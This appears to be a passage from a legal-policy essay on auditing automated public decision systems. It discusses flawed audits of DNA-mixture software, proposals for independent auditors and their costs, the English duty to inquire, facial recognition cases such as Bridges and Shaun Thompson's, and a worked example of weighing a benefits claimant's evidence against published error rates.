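For example, analysts have to estimate how many people's DNA is in a sample, and the software's answer depends heavily on that estimate. Two of the audits used the true number instead. Another audit used analysts' estimates, which were too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples. The audits that used the true number therefore tested the software under easier conditions than it would meet in practice. A benefits department would do the same if it tested its system only on files without data-entry mistakes.

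Under the standard, laboratories should also set limits on the software's use based on the failures they observe, but none of the five did. Some reports contained signs that the developer had done some or all of the audit.

Courts have nevertheless relied on compliance with standards. One federal court held that it weighed in favour of admitting the software's results. Other judges have used audits more critically, excluding results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. They could do this because the laboratories in their cases had set limits.

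The five reports are a small sample, from perhaps a hundred, and all concern one product. Three predate the standard, and only one claims to comply with it. Jin and colleagues, two of whom often testify as experts in cases involving such software, deliberately read the requirements as permissively as possible. Even so, the study gives good reason not to presume that a system is reliable just because its audit complied with a standard. A department could "consider claimants with lodgers" by doing almost nothing, so the standard has to specify the work, for example "re-decide at least 300 cases involving lodgers".

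### Independence, secrecy and cost

Caputo accepts that an agency's own auditors may lack independence or share its blind spots. He would add external auditors, such as the Government Accountability Office and the inspectors general who investigate federal agencies, and a central body to review the systems with the greatest impact. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which is about audits of leading AI companies, prefers private auditors under public supervision. The government would set minimum requirements for independence and competence and penalise negligent or misleading audits. Penalties would be useful in Caputo's plan too, because an auditor whose approval makes a court defer has considerable power and would otherwise have little to lose by being lenient.

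Suppliers may object that an audit would reveal trade secrets. Caputo would have agencies write audit rights into their contracts and state in the dossier what the agencies can't disclose and why. He thinks a system too secret for anyone to evaluate should not decide people's rights. Secrecy is less of an obstacle to measuring errors than to explaining them, because an auditor who re-decides 1,825 cases needs the system's findings and access to the claimants, but not the model's code.

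Another objection is that dossiers, notices and audits add more procedure. Caputo admits that it is odd for an article critical of procedure to propose so much of it, but he answers that checking is generally cheaper than deciding, and that agencies can reuse and automate their audits. He also says that his proposal will have failed if the cost of audits rises in line with the complexity of the models, because the dossier will then be one more layer of paperwork.

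The sampling arithmetic partly supports him. At £300 a case, investigating 1,825 cases costs about £550,000, whether the department decides 100,000 claims or ten million. But the auditor would need 18,250 cases and about £5.5 million to measure the error rate as precisely in each of ten groups, and a more complex system may fail in more ways and so need more groups. Rerunning settled cases makes updates cheap to check, but automation saves much less on the original investigations, because somebody still has to ask the lodger about the rent. Audit costs will probably grow slowly with the number of decisions. It is unknown whether they also grow slowly with complexity, but an agency could find out by publishing what each audit cost and how many errors it found.

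### The duty to inquire in England

English law addresses the same problem through the duty to inquire, which comes from *Tameside*. Paul Craig argues in the 2025 edition of his textbook *Administrative Law* that this duty should be more demanding where AI contributes significantly to a decision. He doubts that the ordinary *Wednesbury* standard is enough, and suggests more searching review where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk.

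Huq replied in December 2026 that the courts don't need a new standard, because the existing duty can cover a system's suitability and reliability. The information an official needs to make a rational decision depends on the circumstances, and the courts have already said that having the relevant information is more important for an authority with wide discretion.

The difference between Huq's and Craig's approaches would matter in a borderline case. Suppose the department tested its system on 300 closed files and found no errors, but none of the files involved a lodger. Under Huq's approach, a court could hold that no reasonable department would have been satisfied with that test, at least if the department knew that many claimants had lodgers. If three of the files did involve lodgers, the court would probably accept the test, because a reasonable department might have thought three were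 enough. But three correct results are compatible with an error rate of up to 63% for people with lodgers. Under Craig's closer scrutiny, a judge could say that three cases were too few when people stood to lose their income.

Courts can use Huq's approach now, and a judge who understood the arithmetic might reach Craig's result with it. Neither Huq's approach nor Craig's gives a system the presumption that Caputo proposes. In England, a good audit would be evidence that the department had made proper inquiries.

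The law already requires something close to an audit for bias. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered facial recognition software that South Wales Police used to look for suspects at public events. Research suggested that such technology could be less accurate for ethnic minorities. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the police failed to show that they had complied with their equality duty because they had not taken all reasonable steps to find out whether the software was trained on unbiased data.

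A claimant who suspects a wider fault has little chance of proving it from her own file. Sales suggests that if there are signs of a systemic problem, courts could shift the burden to the public authority, which would have to explain how its system works and what results it produces. Courts could also hear similar cases together. If ten people with lodgers had lost their benefits in the same way, that might be enough to make the department explain its system.

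Sales is more cautious about judges measuring the problem themselves. In a 2021 case, the Supreme Court warned that courts are poorly equipped to use statistics to decide whether a policy creates an unacceptable risk of unfairness. This strengthens the case for an outside auditor. The Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that the government has not committed to creating a statutory AI oversight body. But the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, has taken on a project about automated decisions in the public sector, according to Local Government Lawyer.

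### A claimant in the other 2%

In February 2024, facial recognition cameras in London mistook Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime volunteer, for his brother, who was wanted for a serious assault. Ball (2026), in *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute*, reports that officers held Thompson for 30 minutes, until photographs of his passport convinced them they had the wrong man.

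Thompson and the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy on the cameras and lost in April 2026. The High Court held that the policy adequately limited where and how officers could use the cameras. Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case* reports that the judges thought a properly evidenced discrimination claim might succeed, but that nobody had developed one. Thompson said he would appeal. The police had separately paid him a settlement, according to Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn't over*.

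The case doesn't show how judges would treat a good audit, because the court was not assessing the accuracy of the cameras. But it does show that a person can be wronged under a lawful policy. Big Brother Watch reports that the police scanned 4.2 million faces in a year. Even if only one of those scans had led to a wrongful stop, which would be an excellent error rate, officers would still have stopped the wrong man.

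Our claimant is in a similar position if the system is right 98% of the time and her case is in the other 2%. An overseer who upheld the decision because of the audit would be wrong about her. If Caputo's presumption extended to the finding that she has a partner, she would have to find a flaw in the system to get her money back. His proposal is more defensible if courts presume only that the testing was sound and the published error rates are accurate.

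The audit can still help decide her case if the overseer starts from the share of "partner" findings that are wrong, which is 130 in 1,000. Suppose she produces two years of text messages about the rent. Investigators have found messages like these in 40% of the cases where the system wrongly found a partner, and in 2% of the cases where it was right. Among 1,000 "partner" findings, 52 single people and about 17 people with partners would therefore have such messages, so someone who has them is about 75% likely to be single. An overseer who started from the headline accuracy of 98% would assume that only 20 of the 1,000 findings were wrong, put the chance that she is single at 29%, and probably turn her down.

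If she wins, the overseer should report the case to the auditor, who can look for other claimants receiving regular payments from someone at the same address. Most of them will never have appealed. The department could then reinvestigate those cases without reopening the thousands of decisions that the fault did not affect.
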